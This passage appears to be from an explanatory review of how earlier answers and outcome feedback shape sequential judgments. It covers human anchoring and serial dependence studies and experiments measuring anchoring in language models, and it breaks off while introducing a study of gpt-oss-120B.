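# Self-anchoring and the use of feedback in sequential judgments by language models

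## What do self-anchoring, serial dependence and outcome feedback mean?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it, one short piece (a token) at a time. People now use these models to make long series of judgments, such as grading a stack of essays or estimating hundreds of costs. For example, someone clearing out a house might ask a model to price twenty used items one by one in a single conversation, including a lamp, a bicycle, some chairs and several copies of the same keyboard. After each answer, the seller types in what the item sold for. By the time the model prices the tenth item, the conversation contains its nine earlier prices and the nine sale prices.

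The model's first nine price estimates may pull its tenth toward them, even if they have no bearing on it. The nine sale prices may also improve the tenth estimate, because they show what buyers pay. In both cases a later number depends on earlier ones, and much of the difficulty in studying the subject is telling whether the model is anchoring on its own estimates or learning from the sale prices.

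### How an earlier answer reaches a later one

The model keeps no memory of the lamp when it moves on to the bicycle. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, an application sends the earlier messages again, including the model's own answers, followed by the new question. Software can do this without the user seeing it, but the earlier text is still part of the input, and OpenAI bills for it. The model's context is everything available to it when it produces its next answer.

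A context has a maximum size, called the context window, which covers the input, the output and any reasoning the model writes along the way. Twenty prices fit easily, but a week of work by an agent (a model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a file system) may not. Some systems then replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may mention an early price only briefly or leave it out. With some models, developers can also keep earlier reasoning in the context, so the model rereads its argument for a price along with the price.

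A model's earlier judgment can also reach it through saved notes, known as agent memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets its model Claude create, edit and delete files in a directory that remains after a conversation ends. Claude checks this directory before it starts a task. If it writes on Monday that the lamp is worth about £40, it can start from that estimate in a new session on Tuesday, even though Monday's conversation is gone.

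A fresh context is a new session in which the model can't see its earlier answers, so the earlier prices can't influence it. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat gives users something close to this. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it neither uses nor creates memories, though the model can still see earlier turns within the same chat. The price the model gives for the bicycle in a fresh context is its stand-alone judgment, which serves as a baseline.

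None of this changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any text. As *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out, an agent that solves a request today will therefore start from scratch on the same request tomorrow unless something outside the model keeps a record. People can inspect such a record, edit it and give it to a different agent, whereas what a model learns in training stays in that model's weights (*Decoupling Memory from Context*, 2026).

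Companies do train models on users' conversations. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on what people write to it unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' data by default. The software company Cursor updates its coding model unusually fast. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. But within one conversation, a model learns only from the text it reads. Even at Cursor's pace, the ninth item's sale price does not change the weights the model uses to price the tenth item a minute later, because that price would first have to be pooled with other users' data in a separate training run.

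### Anchors, assimilation and contrast

An anchor is a number or answer, seen before a judgment, that may pull the judgment toward it. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a given value, then asked for an estimate. The estimates leaned toward that value. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, where an arbitrary initial value shifts later estimates toward it.

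The usual measure is the anchoring index, the difference between estimates made after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. Suppose the model prices the bicycle at £110 after seeing the number 150, and at £90 in another session after seeing 50. The index is 20/100, or 0.2. It is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the model adopts the anchor as its estimate.

An index above zero is a fault only if the model should have ignored the anchor. One experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tests for this by describing the same numbers in two ways, as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as a figure from a reliable reference source. A sensible judge would move its estimate toward the reference source's number and ignore the generator's. The experimenters compute an index on a logarithmic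 scale for each description, and the difference between the two measures how much the model distinguishes good evidence from none.

Self-anchoring is the pull of a judge's own earlier answer on a later judgment, beyond what that answer is worth as evidence. It is harder to isolate than anchoring on a random number, because a judge's own considered answer nearly always has some value as evidence. The pull does not require an instruction to be consistent. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studied conversations in which the model was not told to agree with itself and its earlier answer was simply in the context.

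Psychologists use a similar term, "self-generated anchor", for a starting point that people come up with themselves within a single judgment. For example, when people try to recall the year George Washington was elected president, most start from the year of American independence and adjust. *Psychophysics and the judgment of price* (Matthews and Stewart, 2009) suggested that a person's previous answer in a series might work in the same way. In this report, self-anchoring means this carry-over from one answer to the next.

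Serial dependence, the broader term, is any systematic influence of the previous item or response on the current judgment. The judgment can shift toward the previous item or answer (assimilation), so that a bicycle looks more expensive after an expensive chair, or away from it (contrast), so that the bicycle looks cheaper. Some vision researchers use "serial dependence" only for assimilation, as in *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence*. Both shifts can occur in the same judgment. *Exploring the role of serial dependence in visual time perception* reports a shift toward the previous response and away from the previous stimulus.

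Outcome feedback is information about the true value or what happened, given after a judgment. The seller's report that the lamp sold for £60 is outcome feedback, but the question "Are you sure?" is not, because it gives no information about the lamp. Feedback also gives the judge another number, and Matthews and Stewart noted that this number can itself act as an anchor and mask the influence of the judge's own earlier answer.

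### A new item, the same question, a repeated task

What an earlier answer ought to do depends on what comes next. For a new item, a simple description of the pull is:

*judgment = stand-alone judgment + b × (previous answer − average answer)*

Here *b* is the previous-answer weight, the change in the current judgment per unit of change in the previous answer, with the current item held fixed. The formula subtracts the average answer of the series so that the previous answer has an effect only if it differs from that average. Suppose the model would price the bicycle at £100 in a fresh context, its answers in the series average £100, and it has just priced a chair at £160. With *b* = 0.2, it prices the bicycle at 100 + 0.2 × (160 − 100) = £112. With *b* = −0.2, which is contrast, it prices the bicycle at £88.

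With a constant weight of this size, an error carries over to later answers but shrinks each time. After the £112 answer, if the next two items are also worth £100 on their own, the model's answers are £102.40 and then £100.48. Only 48p of the extra £60 on the chair remains after three items.

Researchers who have no stand-alone judgments to compare with estimate *b* by regression. Matthews and Stewart, whose participants priced photographs of chairs and shoes, predicted each judgment from the current item's true price, the previous item's true price and the previous judgment. Controlling for the current item's price is necessary because consecutive items may happen to have similar prices, which would make consecutive answers similar even if one didn't influence the next. The previous item's price is included because a high answer usually follows an expensive item, and seeing an expensive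 item may affect the next judgment differently from giving a high answer. Without feedback, people's judgments leaned toward their previous answer and slightly away from the previous item's price.

If the seller asks again what the lamp is worth, an identical answer is not a sign of self-anchoring, because the item and the evidence have not changed. A model that changed its price every time it was asked would be worse. Repeating the price is a problem if the seller has since mentioned that the lamp is broken, or if the first answer contained a mistake that the model would not make in a fresh context.

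The keyboards are a repeated task. They are all alike, the model prices each in turn, and each sale reveals something about the next. A standard description of learning in this situation is:

*next estimate = estimate + a × (outcome − estimate)*

The learning rate *a* is the fraction of the last error that the judge adds to the last estimate to make the next one. If the model estimates £40, the keyboard sells for £60 and *a* is 0.3, the next estimate is 40 + 0.3 × 20 = £46. A rate of 0 means that sale prices have no effect on the estimates, and a rate of 1 means that each new estimate equals the last sale price.

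### When the influence is rational

A model's own earlier price contains no fact about the world that was not already available to the model when it gave the price. It can still be useful, because every judgment has some random error in it and combining two judgments averages part of the error away. The cost is bias, since the earlier judgment was about a different thing. Cicchini, Mikellidou and Burr (2018), in *The functional role of serial dependence*, worked out the best compromise for people judging the tilt of striped patches one after another. For two equally reliable readings, as *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* writes it out, the best weight on the previous item is

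*weight = σ² / (2σ² + d²)*

where *σ* is the typical size of the random error in one reading and *d* is the difference between the two items. When the items are identical the weight is one half, a plain average. With a random error of 10 degrees and items 10 degrees apart, it is 0.33. With items 40 degrees apart it falls to 0.056, and an observer who kept using 0.33 would be off by about 13 degrees from bias alone.

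The same arithmetic applies to the bicycle, where the previous answer lay £60 away and pulled the price up by £12. If the model's prices scatter by about £10, the best weight is 0.026, which justifies a pull of about £1.60 and would make most of the £12 self-anchoring. If they scatter by £35, the best weight is 0.2, which justifies the whole £12. Whether a given *b* is a bias therefore depends on how much the judge's answers scatter. The formula assumes that the random errors of the two judgments are independent. Using the previous answer does not reduce a systematic error, such as overpricing everything by a fifth.

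Outcomes are a different matter, since they do bring in new facts, and the question becomes how much to trust the latest one. For a quantity that drifts at random and shows itself only through noisy observations, the Kalman filter, a standard method of statistical estimation, gives the best answer. In the version that Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, use, the learning rate is

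*a = (w + v) / (w + v + s)*

The variance *w* is the judge's present uncertainty about the true value, the variance *v* is how much that value tends to change between observations, and the variance *s* is the noise in a single outcome. The judge should learn faster when it knows little or when the true value changes quickly, and more slowly when single outcomes are unreliable.

For the keyboards, suppose *w* is 210, *v* is 90 and *s* is 700. The going price drifts by roughly £9.50 from one sale to the next, and a single buyer pays about £26 more or less than it. The rate is 300/1,000, or 0.3 as in the example above, and it stays there because each sale removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds before the next. If the going price did not drift, the best rate would fall with each sale, from 0.23 to 0.19 to 0.16 and on toward zero. If buyers all paid exactly the going price, the best rate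 would be 1, and the model should repeat the last sale. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* notes that only the proportions matter, with drift relative to noise fixing the rate in the long run and initial uncertainty relative to noise fixing it at the start.

A real judge has to infer drift and noise from the outcomes, and Piray and Daw show that this is hard because both make outcomes surprising. If a keyboard estimated at £40 sells for £60, keyboard prices may have risen, or one buyer may have been careless. The judge needs a sequence of sales, not just one, to tell drift from noise, because drift makes neighbouring outcomes resemble each other and noise weakens the resemblance.

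The filter is a benchmark, and a judge can learn quite well without matching it. van Beers (2012), in *How Does Our Motor System Determine Its Learning Rate?*, found that people correcting their reaching movements keep one learning rate for each level of feedback quality rather than recomputing it at every step. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, fitted the same equations to the successive estimates of language models.

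Self-anchoring can look like slow learning from outcomes, because moving 0.3 of the way toward an outcome is the same as keeping 0.7 of the earlier estimate. If 0.3 is the best rate and the model moves only from £40 to £42, the £4 shortfall may be due to self-anchoring. The model would also arrive at £42 if it overestimated how erratic buyers are.

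## How do people's earlier answers and outcomes shape their next judgment?

Psychologists have studied for decades how people's earlier answers and outcomes influence their judgments, usually one influence at a time. Most anchoring studies use a number from an outside source, and most studies of learning from outcomes use choices between options rather than estimates. A few experiments combine a person's own earlier answers and the true values in one series of judgments, and these are the closest human parallel to the seller's conversation with the model.

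### Anchors from outside and anchors people produce themselves

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to set an anchor, then asked them what percentage of countries in the United Nations were African. The group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and the group that got 65 gave 45%. The anchoring index, which is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, is 20/55, or 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

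Such results are hard to compare because 65 may be an extreme value for one quantity and an ordinary one for another. To address this, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first asked a calibration group to estimate each quantity without an anchor. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other people, which made the anchors about equally extreme for every quantity. The calibration group's median estimate for the length of the Mississippi was 800 miles. People who first considered whether it was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median of 300, and those who considered 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500. Dividing the 1,200-mile difference between these medians by the 1,930-mile difference between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.62.

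Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of these questions with about 5,000 people in many countries. The effect appeared every time, though it was smaller than in the original:

| Quantity | Low anchor | High anchor | Index, 1995 | Index, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 | 50,000 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 5 million | 0.93 | 0.41 |
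| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 | 45,500 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 | 6,000 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because the first uses medians and the second uses means. The replication also told people whether the true value was above or below the anchor, while the original study asked them. In both studies, the index is lowest for the distance between two American cities, which is probably the quantity people knew most about.

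We would expect that pattern if people treat the anchor as a hint. Someone who assumes that the experimenter picked a sensible number should move toward it, and move further when they know little. Results on buying and selling give this reading some support. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found that the prices students would pay for wine and keyboards shifted toward the last two digits of their social security numbers. The effect disappeared in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012), where the experimenters rolled dice in front of the participants instead. But they also asked for selling prices rather than buying prices, so the dice may not be the reason. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel was just as visibly random, and it still produced anchoring.

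An anchor can also come from the judge's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same product in ascending order. Most people can multiply only the first few terms in that time. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. Both groups extrapolated far too little from a partial result.

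In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich argued that anchors people generate themselves work by a different process from anchors an experimenter provides. When asked to talk through their answers, people mentioned adjusting only if they had generated the anchor themselves. Also only with self-generated anchors, participants who nodded while answering stayed closer to the anchor than those who shook their heads. The proposed explanation is that nodding makes people readier to accept the value they have reached so far. For anchors an experimenter provides, the leading explanation at the time was that considering the number brings to mind facts that agree with it.

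Their later paper, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), addressed why people stop adjusting too soon. They stop at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose someone estimating the year of George Washington's election starts from 1776 and would accept any year from 1780 to 1798. They stop near 1780, although the middle of their range is 1789, the correct year. On this account, people with the time and will to keep adjusting should do better.

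Later work has weakened the case for both the distinction and the remedy. Simmons and colleagues (2010) found that people also make an effort to adjust from provided anchors. This adjustment is harder to detect because people often don't know which direction to adjust in, whereas everyone knows that Washington took office after independence. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, ran three replications with 653 people and found robust anchoring. Neither kind of anchor had a weaker effect on people who enjoy thinking hard, people without a distracting second task, or people warned in advance. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a separate attempt that also found evidence that a warning doesn't help. Anchoring is therefore well established, but the evidence that effort or a warning reduces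 it is poor.

A previous answer in a series doesn't fit neatly into either category. Like 1776, it comes from the judge. But a person who starts from 1776 knows that it is wrong, while a person who has just priced a chair at £160 believes that price, although it answers a different question from the one they now face.

Anchors can shift people's estimates even of what they have just done. In *What have I just done* (Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz, 2015), students climbed a flight of 23 stairs and were immediately asked how many they had climbed. Those who first considered whether it was more or less than 11 gave a mean estimate of 19.9, and those who considered 35 gave 28.0, an anchoring index of 0.34. In another study, everyone correctly solved 22 arithmetic problems and then estimated how many they had got right. The average estimate was 19.7 with an anchor of −128 and 24.1 with an anchor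 of 172, although both anchors were impossible scores. Anchors affected people's judgments of their own behaviour as much as their judgments of someone else's.

### Pricing chairs and shoes

Matthews and Stewart studied how one answer influences the next in three experiments. In the first, 25 staff and students at the University of Warwick estimated the prices of 100 Ikea chairs from photographs. The chairs cost between £6.49 and £489. In the second, 28 people estimated the prices of 110 pairs of women's shoes from the chain Topshop, with three seconds to look and three to answer. In the third, 28 new people priced the same shoes, but saw the true price for three quarters of a second after each answer. The computer shuffled the items separately for each person, so an expensive shoe gave no reason to expect the next one to be expensive.

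For each participant, Matthews and Stewart predicted the current answer from the three quantities described earlier. The average weights were:

| Experiment | Current item's true price | Previous item's true price | Previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs, no feedback (logarithms) | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Shoes, no feedback | 0.43 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Shoes, with feedback | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

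The chair analysis used logarithms because the prices were so uneven. Its weight of 0.16 means that doubling the previous answer raised the next one by about 12%. For the shoes, a previous answer £10 higher raised the next by £1.62. The effect was positive for 23 of the 25 people who priced chairs and 26 of the 28 who priced shoes without feedback. Only the immediately preceding answer had this effect. The effect remained when the shoe analysis included position in the series, so a slow drift in people's answers cannot be the whole cause.

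The negative weight on the previous item's price is a contrast effect, but it only partly offsets the pull of the previous answer. If a shoe costs £10 more, people's estimate of it rises by about £4.30. That higher answer raises the next estimate by 70p, while contrast lowers it by 49p, for a net rise of about 20p. If someone instead overprices a shoe by £10, there is no opposing contrast, and the next estimate rises by the full £1.62. People therefore mostly carried forward their errors. Matthews and Stewart note that other researchers had proposed modelling the errors as correlated, and that doing so in earlier data on loudness and similar judgments usually turns the contrast into assimilation, so the sign of the previous item's effect can depend on which equation a researcher fits.

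The pull of the previous answer was small compared with people's other errors. Without feedback, a person's answers typically lay about £20 from their own average. That was enough to move the next answer by around £3, while their typical error was £30.

Feedback reduced that error to £21.50. It also cut the weight on the previous answer to 0.05, not reliably different from zero, and turned the contrast with the previous price into slight assimilation. Yet the previous trial as a whole still accounted for 3.6% of the variation in answers, compared with 3.9% without feedback. People given feedback seem to have used the previous price as their reference point instead of their previous answer. Without feedback, a person who priced the last shoe at £50 might think the next one looks slightly more expensive and answer £60. With feedback, they can make the same comparison but start from the last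 shoe's actual price.

This result counts against the explanation that inattentive people in the first two experiments were typing roughly the same number again. That habit should survive feedback, and in a few people it may have, since five of the 28 still leaned significantly toward their previous answer. Feedback also taught people what Topshop charges in general. Before, they had overpriced cheap shoes and underpriced expensive ones, but with feedback their answers became more spread out, closer to the spread of the real prices. People who know the price range better have less need of a reference point, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from replacing the anchor and how much from knowing more.

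### Serial dependence in vision

Vision researchers found a similar carry-over in judgments that involve no numbers. *Serial dependence in visual perception* (Fischer and Whitney, 2014) describes an experiment in which people saw a patch of tilted stripes, rotated a bar to match the tilt, and then saw another patch at a random angle. Their responses leaned toward the previous patch when the two tilts were similar. Fischer and Whitney concluded that the previous patch changes what people see. The world is usually stable from one moment to the next, and blending the present with the recent past makes it look stable.

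The main alternative is that people see the new patch's tilt correctly, or even as slightly farther from the previous tilt than it is, and are pulled toward the previous tilt when they decide what to report. Fritsche, Mostert and de Lange (2017), in *Opposite effects of recent history on perception and decision*, separated perception from decision by having people compare patches directly with each other as well as reproduce them from memory. The comparisons were biased away from the previous tilt, while the reproduced angles were biased toward it. Pascucci, Mancuso and colleagues (2019), in *Laws of concatenated perception*, likewise found attraction toward previous decisions and repulsion from previous stimuli, which is also the pattern in the shoe prices.

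*Residual Information of Previous Decision Affects Evidence Accumulation in Current Decision* (Olianezhad, Tohidi-Moghaddam and colleagues, 2016) gives more evidence that the previous decision itself affects the next judgment. Six people judged thousands of times whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and a tone told them whether they were correct. They were more accurate when the dots moved in the direction they had chosen on the previous trial. The effect was large enough to raise someone from 70% correct to about 75%. It did not depend on whether the previous choice had been right, which is hard to explain if the previous stimulus caused it. The effect grew when the experimenters left out trials that followed strong motion. Strong motion adapts the visual system and makes the opposite direction easier to see, which partly cancels the effect of the decision. The sample is tiny,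 though, and two of the six people knew the experiment's design.

Unlike the pull in the shoe-price judgments, this pull persisted despite feedback. One possible reason is that the tone gave people no new reference point. It signaled whether their last answer was right, but each trial's direction was random, so nothing about the last trial could help with the next.

A pull toward earlier input can arise without any decision, simply because the input is noisy. Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026), in *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness*, trained small neural networks with a memory to recover clean frames from grainy first-person video. The training did not reward consistency with earlier frames. After training, the researchers showed the networks striped patches at random angles. Networks trained on noisy video reconstructed each patch with its tilt shifted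 toward that of the previous patch, by 0.5 degrees at the lowest noise level and 2.9 degrees at the highest. A network trained on clean video showed no reliable shift.

In the task the networks had learned, the memory reduced reconstruction error by about 13% at a middle noise level, and the advantage grew with noise. Blending the previous frame with the current one helps in video because the two are usually similar, but in a random series of patches the same blending produces a bias. This bias was strongest when successive patches were fairly similar and faded when they were very different, as in the formula for the best weight on a previous item.

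Higashi and colleagues compared 100 networks trained at the middle noise level with 20 people from a public dataset. The pull was 1.81 degrees in the networks and 1.75 in the people, and in both it was close to zero three items back. The match in size is weaker evidence than the way the pull fades over time and with dissimilarity, because the size depends on the noise level chosen for training. The researchers' own dataset of 83 people fits less well. It at first showed a stronger pull from two items back than from one. Correcting for correlated responses removed much of this pattern, but a pull of 2.1 degrees from two items back remained.

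The networks made no decisions and showed no repulsion, so they cannot establish where the human effect arises. But they show that a system can develop the pull just by learning to handle noise.

### Admissions files, asylum cases and baseball pitches

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely control the order of cases, and the effects they find differ even in direction. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, analysed 26,174 ratings by 117 reviewers of applicants to a graduate programme at a large American university. The more files a reviewer had gone through since last favouring an applicant, the less likely they were to favour the current one (correlation −0.25). This looks like assimilation, with rejections leading to more rejections.

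The correlation could equally come from differences between reviewers. Suppose one reviewer favours half of all applicants and another favours a tenth, and both judge every file only on its merits. The strict reviewer gives fewer favourable ratings, with longer gaps between them. If equal numbers of their decisions are pooled over a long run, the correlation is about −0.22, even with no carry-over from one decision to the next. Reviewers were also free to read files in any order, so similar applicants may have ended up together.

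Echterhoff and colleagues had a second reason to suspect anchoring. They trained a program to predict the admissions committee's final decisions from the application data, without using the order of review. Its agreement with the reviewers weakened after long runs of rejections, which they took to mean that reviewers were starting to let in weaker applicants. That would be contrast, the opposite of what the correlation suggests, so the direction of the effect is unclear from the admissions data.

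Their follow-up experiment varied the order in which 90 online workers read other buyers' product reviews and said whether the products interested them. Alternating strong and weak reviews raised agreement with the original buyers' star ratings by 3%, and using a program to choose the next review from the worker's past decisions raised it by 7%. Order evidently made some difference to the answers, but it is less clear how much of the gain reflects better judgment, because a worker may have no interest in a product that someone else gave five stars.

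*Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) reports clearer evidence of reversals. American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after granting asylum to the previous one. Baseball umpires were about 1.5 points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had just called one. This effect was larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call is least obvious. Cameras record where each pitch goes, so the researchers could compare pitches in nearly the same place. In a field experiment in India, loan officers also tended to alternate between approving and rejecting applications, especially when their pay did not reward accuracy.

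Chen, Moskowitz and Shue favor the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, which is the belief that chance evens out over a short run. A judge who expects about half of all applicants to deserve asylum may feel that a third approval in a row is unlikely, and look harder for reasons to refuse. They could not completely rule out the simpler possibility that an ordinary case looks weak after a strong one.

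Assimilation and contrast therefore seem to come from several processes that can operate in the same series. Assimilation occurs when people compare an uncertain new case with the last one and start from the answer they gave to it. Matthews and Stewart cite a possible example, an analysis of a professional who had missed many cancerous cervical smears. If the professional compared each smear with the one before, a smear that resembled one just passed as normal would pass too. Sensory adaptation produces contrast, as with the dots, and so does the expectation that good and bad cases should alternate.

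Whether a judgment moves toward or away from the previous answer probably depends on how much the judge knows and expects. Someone pricing unfamiliar shoes has no fixed scale and no reason to think a cheap pair must follow an expensive one, so the last answer is a useful guide. An umpire, by contrast, has a well-practised standard and a strong sense of how often strikes occur. The form of the answer does not determine the direction by itself, since the dots and the asylum cases both called for one of two answers and gave opposite results. But it may affect how many earlier items influence a judgment. In the research that Matthews and Stewart review, only the last item matters when people can give any number, while effects go back two or more items when people choose from fixed categories.

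### What people do with outcomes

Feedback helped the people pricing shoes, but that experiment was not designed to measure how fast they learned. To estimate a learning rate, researchers usually repeat one task many times and sometimes change the right answer partway through. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) had people choose repeatedly between two colours. In one phase, the better colour stayed the same and was correct 75% of the time. In the other, the better colour was correct 80% of the time, but the colours swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials. People's learning rates were higher in the changing phase, as they should be under the Kalman filter.

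People also change their learning rate from one outcome to the next. In *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model* (Nassar, Wilson and colleagues, 2010), participants predicted the next number in a noisy series whose average occasionally jumped. Their learning rate rose after surprisingly large errors and fell again while the average stayed stable.

Choosing can distort this learning, because people may give more weight to outcomes that make their choice look right. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) had people choose between pairs of symbols that paid out with different probabilities. In one experiment, they also showed people what the rejected symbol would have paid. People learned more from better-than-expected outcomes when these came from the symbol they had chosen, and more from worse-than-expected outcomes when these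 came from the symbol they had rejected.

Such an imbalance can sustain a belief that the outcomes do not support. Suppose two options each pay £1 half the time and nothing otherwise, so that both are worth 50p on average. Someone who always picks the first, with a learning rate of 0.3 for good news about it and 0.1 for bad news, will come to value it at about 75p, where the gain from a win (0.3 × 25p) equals the drop from a loss (0.1 × 75p). If the rates are 0.1 for good news and 0.3 for bad news about the rejected option, its value settles at about 25p. The person then values the first option about 50p above an identical one, and seeing more outcomes will not close the gap.

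People who tend to repeat their last choice regardless of the outcome will appear to ignore bad news about it. Fitting a model that allows only for learning will then give a low learning rate for losses, even if the cause is repetition. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, fitted a model that allowed for both unequal learning rates and repetition. In their own online experiment, repetition explained the choices better than unequal learning rates did.

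## Do language models anchor on numbers that someone else gives them?

In the simplest anchoring test on a language model, someone else supplies the number. The model reads it along with a question in a fresh context and makes one estimate, so its earlier answers can't influence the result. If the question is what a bicycle is worth, for example, the seller might mention that a shop down the road is asking £150 for a similar one, or that the number 150 bus has just gone past. A model that raises its estimate because of the bus number has made a mistake, since only the shop's price is evidence of what the bicycle is worth.

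### Comparison questions and passing numbers

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors, which covers the two standard designs from psychology. In the first, the model answers a comparison question before giving its estimate. For example, it answers whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimates the number with that exchange still in its context. In the second, the prompt includes an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114, before a question about how much a pelican weighs.

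DeepSeek-R1 drafted candidate questions, and people selected 60 for the first design and 40 for the second, choosing ones that common models could not already answer. Huang and colleagues put each question to eleven models, usually 100 times per condition. In the comparison design, they counted a question as anchored if the high and low anchors led to significantly different answers and the anchoring index was above 0.4. In the other design, they counted a question as anchored if the irrelevant number changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average.

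| Models | Index, comparison first | Questions anchored, comparison first | Questions anchored, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiny models (0.5 to 1 billion parameters) | 0.50–0.62 | 48–50% | 61–68% |
| Five small models (about 4 to 8 billion) | 0.39–0.61 | 38–63% | 29–45% |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 0.34–0.48 | 37–48% | 13–20% |
| Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 0.28–0.32 | 32–33% | 5–15% |

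Nine of the eleven models date from 2024, so these figures mostly describe older models. The larger models were less prone to anchoring, especially on irrelevant numbers. The two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, anchored least, but the evidence that reasoning itself helped is weak. DeepSeek-R1 showed anchoring on 25% of all questions, against 27% for GPT-4o. Qwen3 scored lower, at 22%, but it answered each question only 30 times, which makes a shift less likely to reach statistical significance.

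The measure for irrelevant numbers probably overstates anchoring in the smallest models. It counts a change in the answer even when the answer moves away from the number. It also compares single answers in pairs, so a model whose estimates of a pelican's weight vary by 30% from one try to the next passes the 20% threshold without any anchor. A small average shift is then enough for the question to count as anchored. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which tested six small models that were already old, tracked the direction of the changes. Higher anchors mostly raised the estimates, but by widely varying amounts, and sometimes lowered those of Llama 2 7B.

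Huang and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce anchoring in two of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Telling the models to think carefully did not help. Giving them useful background information raised the share of anchored questions from 35% to 51% in Llama and left it at 40% in Qwen. The best prompt, which asked the model to settle on a standard for its answer before giving it, cut Llama's share to 25% but left Qwen's almost unchanged at 41%.

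### Confidence matters more than accuracy

People anchor less on quantities they know well, and models might be expected to do the same. But a model can be confident and wrong, and Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, separated confidence from correctness. They tested six Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50 factual questions, using the slot-machine sentence from SynAnchors.

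Instead of letting the models write an answer, they fixed nine candidate answers to each question and calculated how probable the model found each one. For Gandhi's age at death, the candidates ran from 64 to 79, and the slot machine stopped on one of those two numbers. Their measure of certainty is the highest of the nine probabilities when the prompt contains no anchor. It is 0.11 for a model with no preference and 1 for a model that puts all its probability on one candidate. The effect of the anchor is the share of probability that moves between candidates:

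*shift = ½ × the sum, over the nine candidates, of |probability without anchor − probability with anchor|*

More certain models shifted their estimates less, by 0.037 (about four percentage points of probability) for each standard deviation of certainty. The figure was 0.052 in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Once the analysis included certainty, the accuracy of a model's unanchored estimate had no detectable effect, so the slot machine influenced a confidently wrong model about as much as a confidently right one. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions.

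Part of this relation may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a model is choosing between two candidates, and the anchor multiplies the odds of one of them by 2.7. If the model was undecided, that candidate's probability rises from 50% to 73%, a change of 23 points. If the model gave it only 5%, the same change in odds raises it to 12.5%, a change of 7.5 points. Certainty would then predict how far the answer moves even if the model had no special ability to disregard irrelevant numbers.

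The relation was steeper in models with further training after the initial stage, such as training to follow instructions. High anchors also had more effect than low ones. With low anchors, only 50% to 64% of shifts in the instruction-trained models went toward the anchor, compared with at least 92% in the base models. A shift after a low anchor in the instruction-trained models therefore often means that the extra sentence disturbed the answer, not that the number attracted it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, which looks for the internal components that carry an anchor's influence, treats the role of confidence as evidence that anchoring is more than a lack of knowledge.

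### Familiar facts and invented quantities

Language models are trained on text that describes famous experiments and their results, so a model might recognise an anchoring study and produce the answer that a participant is supposed to give. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Bose described the task as a study of anchoring in some prompts and as routine estimation in others. Some questions were about general knowledge, and others were about commodities that Bose had made up.

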